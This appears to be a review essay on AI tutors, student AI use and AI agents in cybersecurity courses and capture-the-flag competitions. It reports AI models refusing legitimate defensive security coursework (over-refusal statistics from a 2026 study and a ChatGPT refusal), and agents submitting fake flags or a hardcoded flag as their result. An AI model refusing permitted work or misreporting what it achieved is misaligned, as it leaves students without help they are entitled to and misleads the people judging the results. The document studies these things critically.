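The designers of SENSAI, an AI tutor, did not give it solutions to the challenges because they assumed that security students would try to trick it into revealing anything hidden. It can still work out solutions itself. Tompkins and colleagues checked its last reply in 379 conversations and found that 14.5% gave the solution.

The researchers think this figure is slightly too high, because students who get the solution tend to stop asking. But the check missed any solution that the tutor gave earlier in a conversation. The study also used popular, fairly simple challenges, so the rate may differ for harder ones.

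As models improve, withholding solutions from an AI tutor does less to stop it from giving them to students. A tutor that can solve every challenge can give away every answer, and only its instructions make it less likely to do so.

### What the students asked

Two people developed a set of categories by sorting 4,000 of the messages, and GPT-5.2 then applied the categories to the whole collection. Its labels agreed well with the human labels on a test sample.

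| What the student did | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the tutor to check or fix something | 34.7% | "can you check input.py now" |
| Gave information | 21.8% | "output.txt is empty after i run the command" |
| Asked how to do a step, or for some code | 17.2% | "how do i send a cookie using nc" |
| Asked for direction or general help | 13.3% | "what do i do from here" |
| Asked for an explanation | 7.8% | "how does sql injection work?" |
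| Asked for the whole solution | 3.5% | "lets write the full script to solve this challenge" |
| Other | 1.7% | "you are useless" |

The 3.5% figure understates how readily students asked for whole solutions. About 19% of conversations with four or more student messages included at least one such request.

The students also knew that the researchers would read their messages, and the course rules banned other AI tools. Anyone who wanted a finished answer had good reason to ask ChatGPT privately. One student admitted in the survey to switching to ChatGPT. The 3.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often students sought complete solutions from AI.

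### Three styles of conversation

Tompkins and colleagues divided the 25,261 conversations into three styles. Just over half (53.7%) were "Short", with at most three messages from the student. For instance, one student worked through an encryption challenge step by step, asking "do you need to pad this challenge?", then how to convert a key to bytes, and finally "how can I determine what the IV is?" (The IV is the random starting value in modes such as CBC.)

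For the longer conversations, the researchers used a statistical model that infers a student's goal from the type of each message, then groups conversations in which the goals change in similar ways. Two groups fitted the data best.

In "Reactive" conversations (23.8% of the total), students often began confused, then kept pasting output and waiting for a diagnosis. One student setting up a firewall wrote "it didnt do anytihng", pasted the commands, and later added "so did not work". The student sent nine such messages in a row without asking why the commands had failed.

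In "Proactive" conversations (22.5%), students usually had a specific question or a partial solution. One was puzzled that the program rejected a password that seemed to match. After two exchanges, the student asked, "is it because there is an endline?" The student was right, as an invisible line break at the end of the text had prevented the match. The student then asked how to put the password in a file and feed it to the program.

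The two longer styles are not always easy to tell apart. The model's confidence in its choice was at least 70% for about three-quarters of the longer conversations.

### Which students finished the challenges

Students completed the challenge in 94.6% of Short conversations, 90.7% of Proactive ones and 87.5% of Reactive ones. Tompkins and colleagues compared the styles within each topic using odds, the chance of finishing divided by the chance of not finishing. The odds are about 17.5 to 1 for Short conversations and 7 to 1 for Reactive ones, so the odds ratio is 2.5. The ratios below account for some students finishing more challenges than others.

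| Topic, in course order | Short compared with Reactive | Proactive compared with Reactive |
|---|---|---|
| Linux commands | 3.64 | 1.54 |
| Data and access | 2.29 | 0.89 |
| Web and SQL | 3.74 | 1.35 |
| Web security | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| Computer architecture | 3.61 | 1.45 |
| Network security | 1.64 | 1.09 |
| Cryptography | 1.75 | 1.07 |
| Reverse engineering | 1.44 | 1.57 |
| Binary security | 1.92 | 1.62 |

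Short and Reactive differed statistically significantly in every topic except reverse engineering. Proactive and Reactive did not differ significantly in any single topic, but their average difference across all nine topics was significant (1.27, p = 0.008).

Error messages may explain some of the variation between topics. In the reverse-engineering challenges, students work out what input a program accepts, and a wrong input returns a message such as "ERROR: Incorrect width!" Students can paste this in to show the tutor what went wrong. In computer architecture and binary security, a failed attempt often produces a crash and almost no explanation, so the tutor can only offer general advice.

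Tompkins and colleagues emphasise that the gap between Proactive and Reactive completion rates grew from under 1 percentage point in the Linux topic to 14.3 points in binary security. Much of this growth probably occurred because students finished the challenge in 99% of the Linux conversations, which left almost no room for a gap, compared with 80.4% in binary security. The odds ratios for the two topics are nearly the same (1.54 and 1.62), so the growing gap doesn't show that asking good questions matters more in harder work.

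### Why style may not be the cause

Getting stuck could make a student's conversation Reactive, rather than the other way round, so it isn't clear that students should learn to hold Proactive conversations. A student who is stuck sends more messages and more error output, and may eventually ask for the answer. One student wrote "can you just give me the answer?" after 13 messages about a faulty program. The statistical model sorts a conversation by everything in it, so these messages can make it count as Reactive.

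Stronger students may ask better questions and be more likely to finish anyway, so the researchers separated differences between students from differences within the same student's work. Students who were Proactive in half of their longer conversations were about 3.1 percentage points more likely to complete a challenge than those who were Proactive in a quarter. A given student was about 1.3 points more likely to finish in a Proactive conversation than in a Reactive one (p = 0.032).

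The 1.3-point difference is the more useful figure for a teacher because it compares students with themselves. It amounts to roughly one more finished challenge per 100 long conversations. Style may not cause even this difference, since a student who knows networking but not cryptography will probably ask sharper questions about networking and solve more networking challenges.

Students who used the tutor more did not get better grades either. For each topic, the researchers compared the grades of students who had at least two conversations with the tutor and students who had one or none. The averages differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.7 points lower to 2.1 points higher. The tutor may still have helped, because students who found a topic hard had more reason to use it. A finished challenge or a good grade also doesn't show what a student could do without the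 tutor.

A fairer test would assign the style at random. For instance, half the students might have to say what they had tried and what they expected to happen before the tutor replied. The researchers could then compare how the two groups did on a new challenge without the tutor.

### SENSAI and human teaching assistants

Students who had also used the course's human teaching assistants generally preferred them to SENSAI, the AI tutor. About 61% rated SENSAI worse at clearing up confusion, 58% at explaining concepts, and 50% at finding bugs. SENSAI's main advantage was that it was always available. Some students also felt less judged when they asked it a simple question.

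Researchers analysed survey answers from 293 students. About half agreed that the tutor SENSAI helped them complete challenges, and 41% agreed that they could trust its information. Students who had more Proactive conversations trusted it slightly less. In an earlier survey by Nelson and colleagues, 78% called the tutor useful, but only 42 people answered, and they may have liked it more than most students did. The later survey gave students extra credit for answering.

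Fifty-seven percent of the students stopped using SENSAI or cut back during the term, most often because it was bad at harder challenges. One student complained that it "just keeps going in the same circle". Current models would probably do much better with these challenges than GPT-4o did, so this complaint may be out of date.

Tompkins and colleagues recommend using the tutor alongside human assistants, with students going to people for deeper explanations. This fits the preferences students reported in the survey, but they may not have learned more from the human assistants.

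### Twenty-six graduate students in Dublin

In *Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies*, Ferrari, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), from two Dublin universities, examined whether students do better when they use an assistant in more varied ways. They analysed 26 graduate students on a part-time cybersecurity course, nine of whom had more than ten years of professional experience. The students had to fix vulnerabilities in a web application, and all 26 used ChatGPT and submitted their full conversations.

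The researchers identified 14 patterns of use, such as debugging, exploring other solutions and asking why a safeguard works. They then fitted this formula to the grades, which could go up to 100:

grade = 61.95 + 3.11 × patterns used + 3.71 × high expertise

"High expertise" is 1 for students who scored above 3 out of 5 on an earlier security test and 0 for the others. A student with lower expertise who used four patterns has a predicted grade of 61.95 + 3.11 × 4 = 74.4. With eight patterns, the predicted grade is 86.8. Both predictions are 3.7 points higher for a student with high expertise.

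The 12-point difference between four patterns and eight is very uncertain. The plausible range for each extra pattern is 0.28 to 5.95 points, so four more could mean a difference of about 1 to 24 points. For high expertise, the range runs from 8 points lower to 16 points higher. A test of whether patterns and expertise together help to predict the grade at all gave p = 0.067, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The formula explains only about 21% of the variation in grades.

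The number of patterns a student uses may partly reflect effort. A student who works for ten hours and tries to fix every flaw will probably run into more kinds of problem, and so use ChatGPT in more ways, than one who gives up after two hours. One of the 14 patterns is copying code without careful review, so the formula, taken literally, predicts a higher grade for a student who starts doing that too.

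The researchers also compared grades for each pattern separately. The 23 students who asked ChatGPT for code to apply a named safeguard averaged 26.5 points more than the three who did not, but one very low grade in such a small group could account for much of this difference. After the researchers corrected for testing so many patterns, none showed a statistically significant difference in grades.

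The paper's methods section lists nine students with lower expertise and 17 with high expertise, but its results section lists 10 and 16. The percentages in the results fit the second pair. With only 26 participants, moving one student between groups could noticeably shift an estimate.

Ferrari and colleagues present their findings as ideas for future experiments. Asking ChatGPT to explain a fix and then testing that fix is sensible, but this study can't show that doing so raises grades.

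### Better exercises

NTNU graded students on the number of flaws they found and fixed, and Arizona State on the number of challenges they completed. An AI assistant can now do much of this work. Li and colleagues suggest having students write reports that compare different tools, and Ferrari and colleagues suggest rewarding students who document how they checked and changed ChatGPT's suggestions. Both ideas shift attention from the answer to how students reached it. But an AI tool can also write the reports and documentation, a problem Li and colleagues acknowledge for discussion questions.

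A short supervised task would be harder to fake. For example, after the folder-listing challenge, a teacher could give students a version of the website that blocks semicolons. Students who had understood the attack would know that `&&` can also start a second command. They could then repair the site and explain why blocking one more symbol is not enough. Students who had only copied the input that worked would probably get stuck.

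Tompkins and colleagues recommend clearer error messages because both students and the tutor struggled when a failed attempt revealed nothing. This is good advice for practice exercises, but in marked homework the same messages would help a coding agent that can read each error and try again until it finds the flag.

The Arizona State challenges counted for 80% of the course grade, so students had a strong incentive to get outside help. NTNU avoided that incentive by basing the grade on an exam, but a written exam may not show whether a student can find a flaw in a running program. A course could let students use AI freely for practice and base more of the grade on supervised practical work. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) similarly recommends that organisers of competitions that allow AI consider overreliance and how people reached their results, as well as the final score.

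### Refusals that get in the way of learning

An AI assistant may also refuse to help with legitimate coursework. In the NTNU test, ChatGPT first suggested an SQL injection attack that used the wrong table name. When the teaching assistant gave it more of the code, ChatGPT stopped providing attacks and replied that working examples "might encourage malicious activities".

Companies have good reasons for such refusals. The same instructions would help someone attack a real website, and a general chatbot usually can't verify that the target is a practice system. But a security student has to learn how attacks work in order to prevent them.

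*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refused 2,390 legitimate defensive requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, counting evasive answers that were too general to be useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 19.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 at 6.6%.

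The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues describe the two sets as equivalent in meaning. But they sorted existing requests by keyword, so those with attack vocabulary may also have been for riskier tasks. Refusal rates also differed by task, with the models refusing 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and none about reading system logs.

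Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't seem to help. It refused 21.8% of requests that included a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders), compared with 11.6% of those without one. Students may have added these statements mainly to requests they expected the model to refuse, which could explain part of the difference. However, when the researchers removed the statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that the statements themselves made refusals more likely, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim.

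Those models are old, but some restrictions remain in late 2026. Anthropic lets all users look for vulnerabilities in their own code and fix known ones, but warns that its safeguards may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether an attack works. Security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, and considers applicants' identity, their intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Students in a first security course may struggle to meet such conditions.

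A university may have more options than an individual student. Organisations that use Claude through Anthropic's API can apply for any of the company's three levels of access. A course can also run its own tutor and explain the setting in the tutor's standing instructions, as Arizona State does with SENSAI. The main complaints about SENSAI did not include refusals to discuss attacks, though nobody has tested whether its instructions prevented such refusals.

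Before term starts, teachers can try the exercises with the assistants students are likely to use. If an assistant refuses to help with a necessary step, the course notes can explain that step. Otherwise, two students could ask the same harmless question and only one would get help, because they use different assistants.

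## Student hacking competitions before and after capable AI

Capture-the-flag competitions use the same kind of challenges as the Arizona State course, but students play for prizes and rankings instead of grades. The organisers publish challenges in subjects such as cryptography, web attacks and reverse engineering, and each flag earns points. Students can practise attacks legally, and many put in long hours even though no course requires it. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), who run a student competition programme at the University of Warwick, add in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* that employers and national teams use the results to find talent.

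One typical challenge, called obligatory-rsa, involves two public keys for RSA, a common encryption method. Each key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. RSA is safe because it is very hard to recover the primes from their product, but the two keys in this challenge share a prime. With tiny numbers, the products might be 77 (7 × 11) and 91 (7 × 13). Their greatest common divisor is 7, and dividing each by 7 gives the other two primes. A computer can do this quickly even when the numbers have hundreds of digits.

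A player once had to recognise this weakness, or find an account of a similar one, and then write a short program. Software could already automate parts of an attack, but a person had to choose the right tool and interpret the result. A high score therefore showed that somebody on the team knew a fair amount about security and kept trying when an attack failed.

### Six years of picoCTF

Carnegie Mellon University has run picoCTF, one of the largest student hacking competitions, since 2013. In 2026 it drew 14,286 people in 2,978 teams. About 30% were in middle or high school, and the rest were university students and independent learners, so the results do not describe university students alone.

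In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), who work at the university institute that runs picoCTF, compare six years of results. They focus on the teams ranked 6 to 50, which are very good but not quite the best:

| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th | Teams that finished everything within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
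| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

In 2026 the top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so only their finishing times separated first place from fiftieth. Kearns and colleagues see early signs of this in 2025, but the table hardly supports that, because the gap in points was the same as in 2024 and the teams solved a smaller share of the hard challenges.

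The median time for the first team to solve each hard challenge was between 40 and 340 minutes in the earlier years and 5 minutes in 2026. These times describe only the fastest team on each challenge, so a few teams with very good agents could have produced most of the change.

The change also extended much further down the rankings. The share of the whole field that solved a typical hard challenge rose from 5–7% to more than 18%. Nearly half of active first-time players solved at least one hard challenge, compared with 20–26% in most earlier years. The share of American school teams that did so rose from about one in five to half in a single year.

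### Was it AI?

The platform records flags and times, but not the software people use on their own computers. Kearns and colleagues therefore argue that AI is the explanation by ruling out three others.

The organisers say the challenges were no easier than before. This is plausible, but it is their own judgement, and they did not have people try the old and new challenges without AI. They also have a good argument for ruling out leaked flags. Leaks have usually caused a late burst of solutions from weaker teams, but in 2026 the fast solutions came as soon as the competition opened, on new challenges.

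The third explanation is that stronger players entered. The researchers reply that everyone's results would then have improved, but returning players did worse. Of the players who returned before AI tools were common, 84% improved their percentile (the share of the field they beat). Only 41% of those whose second competition was after 2023 did.

This reply doesn't work, because a percentile depends on how other players perform. Suppose a student solves 15 challenges and beats 6,000 of 10,000 players. The next year she solves 20 but beats only 5,000 of 10,000, because the newcomers are much better. Her percentile falls from 60 to 50 even though she solved more challenges. Most picoCTF players each year are newcomers, so an influx of strong ones would produce the pattern that the researchers treat as evidence against such an influx.

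Kearns and colleagues accept that a stronger field explains part of the fall from 84% to 41%, but think the fall is too large for that to be the whole reason. They suggest that some returning players used AI without learning much. However, they don't calculate how large a fall the stronger field would cause. They also say that returning players improved less on hard challenges, which might be better evidence, but they give no figures.

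The two groups also differ in other ways. The earlier one has 800 people who all played in 2021 and 2022. The 2022 competition had an expanded set of challenges for beginners, so the 84% may reflect that unusual year. The later group has 3,824 people and probably includes more casual players. Separate results for each year would help, since the field as a whole changed little until 2026.

The 41% figure is therefore weak evidence that AI harmed anyone's skills, and none of these players took a test without AI. The researchers also have a stake in this conclusion, because they use it to support their platform's move from competitions to courses and credentials. AI is still the most likely cause of the sudden jump in scores, mainly because other evidence shows that models could solve such challenges.

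### Claude enters student competitions

Anthropic entered Claude in several competitions in 2025. The first attempt at picoCTF was improvised. According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers*, the researcher Keane Lucas was in a hotel when he noticed that the competition had started, and pasted the first challenge into the ordinary chatbot. Anthropic reports these results:

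| Competition in 2025 | Claude's result |
|---|---|
| picoCTF | Solved 32 of 41 challenges, 297th of 10,460 teams |
| Western collegiate cyber defence, qualifier | 10th of 28 teams |
| Western collegiate cyber defence, regional | 6th of 9 teams |
| PlaidCTF, for advanced players | Solved none |
| DEF CON qualifier, for experts | Solved none |

In the two defence competitions, students protect a network while professionals attack it. Claude had some advantages, since the attackers were less aggressive towards it in the qualifier and it did not have to protect devices such as security cameras in the regional. But it never logged in to one server that showed visitors an animated aquarium, because the text drawings of fish filled the model's limited working memory and it lost track of its task.

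In picoCTF in March 2025, a team of beginners could have left 32 of the 41 challenges to Claude and spent its time on the other nine. Yet the top teams' results that year looked normal, so probably few of them were using AI that well. Claude made its fastest progress after the researchers gave it Kali Linux, a system with ready-made hacking tools, and most students would not have had such a set-up.

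By early 2026 the models were much better. Macaulay and colleagues report that the models solved nearly all the challenges on attacking compiled programs in the qualifier for DiceCTF, a difficult international competition. Players noticed a jump in the models' ability in January and February, which fits the timing of the change at picoCTF.

The same has happened on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) reports falling solution times and more teams completing every challenge. However, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, as of August, teams with AI were faster but the top human team solved more challenges.

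In the most recent test, from December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute has built, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. The institute turned off the models' safeguards and nobody defended the network, so a student with the public version might get less help. But typical student challenges are far easier than that network.

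### University students and agents on the same challenges

For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour competition on a university campus. The 17 challenges were new, so no model could have been trained on the answers. Of the 95 players, 41 joined the study and could use an assistant with Claude models. Nearly all of these participants were university students. The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges.

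The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and its computing cost about $95. Its developers later gave it a little help with the five challenges it had failed. It solved two of them, raising its score to 5,700 points, which would have won. In one of those two, the agent had wasted its budget trying to open a program that needed a screen, so a person told it to read the program's code instead.

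The students relied on the assistant more than they had expected. Beforehand, 80% said they would work by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with a request such as "solve this". Most had said they would rather understand a command before running it, but the median time between the assistant's suggestion and the student's reply with the output was 23 seconds, and students almost never rejected a command.

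Of the students who knew little about security but had a lot of experience with AI, 64% got medium or high scores. Tang and colleagues conclude that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. However, they measured AI experience by how many security challenges a student had already solved with AI. These students had therefore practised on very similar challenges, so it is hard to tell whether skill with AI or skill at security challenges helped them.

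Some beginners used the assistant to learn. One kept asking what things meant, applied the answers to the next step, and finished second among the players with no experience. The scoreboard doesn't show whether a student learned this way or pasted in the challenge and got lucky.

### A competition that allows AI

New York University and its partners run a competition in which teams have to use AI. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* describes its three tracks in 2025:

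| Track | Entrants | Challenges | Time | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-class | 29 beginners in 18 teams | 5 | Five weeks | Build a simple agent, with lessons and demonstrations |
| Standard | 265 people in 75 teams | 16 | Ten days | Chat with a model, run an agent or combine the two |
| Expert | 5 people in 2 teams | 50 | Three months | Build a fully autonomous agent |

Only 22 of the 75 teams in the standard track handed in a valid solution. The teams that gave AI more independence solved more challenges:

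| Approach in the standard track | Teams | Average solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People directed a model through chat | 17 | 2.7 | 1 to 8 |
| Autonomous agent | 2 | 5.5 | 5 to 6 |
| People and an agent together | 3 | 7.7 | 5 to 9 |

(Adding up the paper's separate counts for each challenge gives an average of 3.2 for the chat teams, not 2.7.)

Two or three teams are far too few to rank these approaches. The best chat team solved more challenges than either agent team. The organisers acknowledge that teams chose their own approach, and that people who can build an agent probably know more about programming and security to begin with. Neither agent team solved any of the three reverse-engineering challenges, but each was solved by at least one team that combined people with an agent.

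When students were simply allowed to use AI, they often depended on it instead of thinking through problems with it. The organisers had GPT-5.2 classify 48 conversations from the chat teams, and it labelled 29 as showing dependence on the AI. These conversations averaged fewer than two exchanges. Two people checked 15 of the labels and agreed with 12.

The scoring rules try to reward the process as well as the flags. Challenges solved count for 30% of the score, creativity in using AI for 50%, and a final presentation for 20%. A team that gets 40% for challenges, 80% for creativity and 75% for its presentation receives:

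0.3 × 40 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.2 × 75 = 67

A team that solves every challenge but gets 30% for creativity and 50% for its presentation scores only 55. Autonomous agents can also earn a bonus of up to 25%. These rules suit a competition about designing AI tools, but the winner may not be the team that knows most about security.

Teams must submit their full AI conversations or a log of everything their agent did. In one entry for the obligatory-rsa challenge, the program found the shared prime but then printed a hardcoded flag. The judges couldn't tell where the flag had come from, so they rejected the entry. They also rejected a supposedly autonomous entry in which a person had told the agent which attack to use. These records can show how a team got its flag, but not whether its members could do it again. The organisers plan to add tests before and after the competition.

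### What organisers can do

Macaulay and colleagues advise organisers to decide first whether a competition is meant for learning or for ranking people, then set AI rules that fit. Organisers can allow AI freely in a competition for learners, but when selecting a national team they need to know what each person can do.

Some competitions ban AI. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* rules out chatbots, agents and AI autocomplete. Players at the final praised the ban, according to EPFL, the Swiss university that reported on the event, but people who dislike the ban may not enter. Bans are easiest to enforce in person. At one British final, the organisers gave players locked-down laptops with copy and paste disabled. One player still reached an AI feature through a search page, which the organisers discovered by inspecting network traffic.

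Online, the organisers can't see anyone's screen. Breaking the rule pays whenever this holds:

gain from cheating > chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught

If winning is worth $1,000 to a player and getting caught would cost the equivalent of $5,000, cheating pays unless the chance of detection is at least 20%.

RITSEC, an online student-run competition, raised that chance considerably. Its organiser sylvie explains in *ritsec 2026* that players could ask a chatbot about a concept but not show it the challenge files. They also had to submit each flag as soon as they found it, which makes the recorded times more informative. The organisers looked for invented flags, required written solutions from prizewinners and interviewed the top teams. Macaulay and colleagues report that the organisers banned about a hundred teams afterwards. Unusually fast solutions led to a closer look but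 were never enough for a ban, which is sensible because some people are that fast.

Competitions can run separate divisions for players who use AI and those who don't. UMassCTF added an "Old Fashioned" division in 2026 because agents were solving the easy and medium challenges that beginners learn from. HFCTF, a community event, also kept separate AI and no-AI scoreboards, as its team lead describes in *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* (dax, 2026). Separate divisions still rely on honesty, and the human division needs prizes. KalmarCTF offered none for its no-AI scoreboard, and a player told Macaulay and colleagues that a similar division elsewhere drew little interest because it had no prizes.

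Some organisers instead write challenges that AI can't solve. At the Swiss competition Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of the 30 challenges. The other three involved an enormous file, a game on a physical console and tricking the organisers in person. If a challenge is difficult for AI only because it is clever, AI can usually solve it once somebody publishes the solution and a new model trains on it.

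picoCTF plans challenges that require players to explain their method and its limits as well as submit a flag. A model can write that explanation too, so an interview is better evidence, but 14,000 players are too many to interview. picoCTF also plans more events within single classrooms, where a teacher can watch and ask questions. Kearns and colleagues say its planned badges for completing a sequence of challenges would show sustained work. The badges are less convincing because an agent can complete a sequence as easily as a single challenge.

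Competitions could test how well students supervise agents. In 2026, some picoCTF players left agents to work alone, and the agents submitted fake flags they had found on websites. When the organisers disqualified these players, several protested that they had not meant to cheat and asked picoCTF to get the websites taken down. picoCTF is now building lessons on how to limit an agent, check its results and notice when it has failed. iCTF (2026), a competition for school and undergraduate teams, has added tasks involving AI agents, which made up 16 of the 39 challenges in its high-school division. A good score on such tasks could be useful to an employer, but a student might earn it without being able to find the shared prime in the obligatory-rsa challenge.

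## Surveys and records of everyday coursework use

Teachers who set ordinary homework usually see only the finished program, whereas competition organisers can at least see when competitors submit each flag. To study homework, researchers therefore have to ask students how they used an assistant or have them keep a record.

### How many students use AI

In December 2025, the polling firm Savanta questioned 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) report in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89% in the previous survey and 53% in the one before.

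Much of this use was fairly modest. For assessed work, 61% had asked AI to explain concepts and 49% had used it to summarise an article. A quarter had included AI text after editing it, and 12% had included it unedited, up from 3% two years earlier. Even the 12% figure does not measure cheating, because some courses allow this.

The survey covers students in all subjects, and only 17% of them had used AI to write computer code, including code for jobs and hobbies. About a fifth of students from professional and managerial households had done so, compared with 13% of those from households where the main earner did manual work or was unemployed. The two groups may study different subjects, and cost may not explain the gap, since free assistants exist.

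A larger UK survey found much less use. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports that almost a third of more than 6,000 students said they did not use AI in their studies. The wording may explain part of the gap, because HEPI's list of uses included searching the internet with AI. A student who reads the AI summary above their search results could tick that box and still think of themselves as a non-user.

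The figures for computing students come from smaller groups. *On the Role and Impact of GenAI Tools in Software Engineering Education* (2025) covers 130 students at two universities, and all but 11 of those who answered the question had used AI for coursework. In *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty* (2026), about 36% of data science students used AI tools frequently or very frequently in their courses, while 15.5% never did. Coding help was the most common use, at 69.4%. The researchers suspect that some students under-reported their use.

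At the University of California, Los Angeles, 30% of 6,639 graduating students across all subjects had used AI to generate code for coursework, according to *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026). None of these surveys shows how much of a typical student's code an AI assistant writes.

### Trust, routine use and thinking habits

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) asked whether students who routinely use AI also think less about their coursework. They surveyed STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025, and kept 299 of the 392 responses.

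The students rated statements about themselves from 1 to 5. Software combined the ratings into a score for each trait, such as trust in AI or the habit of questioning claims, and then estimated how strongly the scores went together:

| Link between two scores | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI and routine use | +0.64 |
| Routine use and reflection on one's own understanding | −0.66 |
| Routine use and critical thinking | −0.41 |
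| Routine use and wanting to know why something works | −0.21 |

The estimates are in standard deviations. A student whose AI use is one standard deviation above average has a predicted reflection score 0.66 standard deviations below average. For a student who trusts AI one standard deviation more than average, the model predicts AI use 0.64 standard deviations above average and, through that use, a reflection score about 0.42 standard deviations below average (0.64 × 0.66).

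In the model, students who liked technology, felt confident with computers and were comfortable taking risks were the most prone to heavier AI use, which was associated with less thinking. Previous experience with AI did not protect students from this pattern.

The model can't show that AI use causes the loss, because the researchers chose the direction of each link before running it, and the software estimated only the link's strength. Thinking habits may affect AI use instead, since a student who enjoys working things out may have less interest in asking an assistant. A heavy workload could also lead to both more AI use and less reflection. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found only associations, though they also suggest a "cognitive debt cycle" in which AI use weakens habits and weaker habits lead to more use. Testing this would require surveying the same students several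 times over a year or more.

The scores also measure students' own descriptions of their thinking rather than its quality. The recall experiments described earlier are better evidence of cause, but not of lasting habits.

### What first-year students asked for

Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) examined the prompts students wrote in *Who Is Doing the Thinking?* They teach a first-year software engineering course at the University of Sydney in which teams build an app with Microsoft's Power Apps, which requires little ordinary programming. The course allows AI, and each week students either declared that they had not used it or submitted a journal with their prompts. The journals were not graded, and the teachers promised never to use them to lower a grade.

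The researchers graded 962 prompts from 105 students by what the student contributed, ignoring the assistant's answer:

| Level | What the student does in the prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hands over the task, for example by pasting in the assignment or writing "fix it" | 15.8% |
| 1 | Asks a general question, such as "What is a primary key?" | 25.1% |
| 2 | Asks for one part of the app and says what it is for | 17.9% |
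| 3 | Also gives the requirements that the part has to meet | 5.3% |
| 4 | Shows something they have built and asks for a diagnosis or evaluation | 12.4% |
| 5 | Sets out alternatives or limits and explores possible designs | 23.6% |

Shakiba and Chaffey emphasise that 84.2% of the prompts contained some contribution from the student. This count is generous, because level 1 includes questions anybody could ask, and a prompt with several parts received the level of its highest part. But short follow-ups are judged strictly, so "Fix it" counts as delegation even if the student described the problem carefully in the previous message.

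Students handed over the task in 19.8% of prompts in weeks with a deadline, compared with 13.3% in other weeks. A simple test of this difference gives p = 0.009, but it treats the 962 prompts as if each came from a different person. One student who always pastes in the assignment could raise the rate by sending 30 prompts the night before a deadline, without any student becoming more likely to hand over the task. When the researchers accounted for repeated prompts from the same student, the odds of handing over the task were 1.28 times as high in deadline weeks, with a plausible range from 0.93 to 1.75. Deadlines may therefore make no difference or a fairly large one.

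Among the 27 students who submitted journals most regularly, 12 delegated more in deadline weeks, eight delegated less and seven did not change. About two-thirds of the variation in level was between prompts by the same student, so teachers can't neatly divide a class into students who think and students who delegate. The kind of work mattered more than the deadline, as students explored designs early in the project and diagnosed faults later.

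Students chose what to put in their journals, and 40 of the 145 declared that they had not used AI. Someone who had pasted in a whole assignment might well have left that conversation out, despite the teachers' promise, so the 15.8% probably understates the true rate.

### Why similarity checkers miss generated code

For decades, teachers have looked for copying with programs such as MOSS, which compares every submission with the others in the class. It ignores names and layout and looks for matching runs of code, so it would easily catch two students who handed in the same timetable function with different variable names.

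*The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) points out that generated code looks like original work to a plagiarism checker because there is no earlier copy for it to match. *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) reports that MOSS, one such checker, found only two or three suspicious cases per assignment in a spring 2026 course at Purdue University in Indiana. Staff who examined the students' work another way concluded that nearly half of the class had used AI.

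These checkers are still of some use to teachers. In *Same Same But Different* (2025), programs written by GPT-4 resembled one another more than programs written by people did. A teacher could therefore ask an AI assistant for several solutions and add them to the comparison. This works less well if students use different assistants, rewrite the code or get help with only part of it. It also works poorly on very short exercises, where solutions students write themselves also look alike.

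### AI-code detectors and false accusations

AI detectors look for signs of machine writing in a single submission, such as unusually predictable wording. Most well-known detectors were made for prose. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) summarises two tests of them on code. In one, Orenstrakh and colleagues ran eight public detectors on 124 student submissions from before ChatGPT and 40 ChatGPT samples, and accuracy fell sharply on programs. In the other, Suh and colleagues found that five detectors could not reliably distinguish 5,069 human Python solutions from ChatGPT's answers to 13 versions of the request.

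Newer detectors made for code do better overall but can still be unfair. *From Tokens to Files* (2026), which presents one such detector, reports that its false-alarm rate for the worst-affected programming language was about ten times the overall rate. It also warns that the lines the detector highlights are much less reliable than its verdict on the whole file. A teacher may nevertheless find a highlighted line more convincing than a bare percentage.

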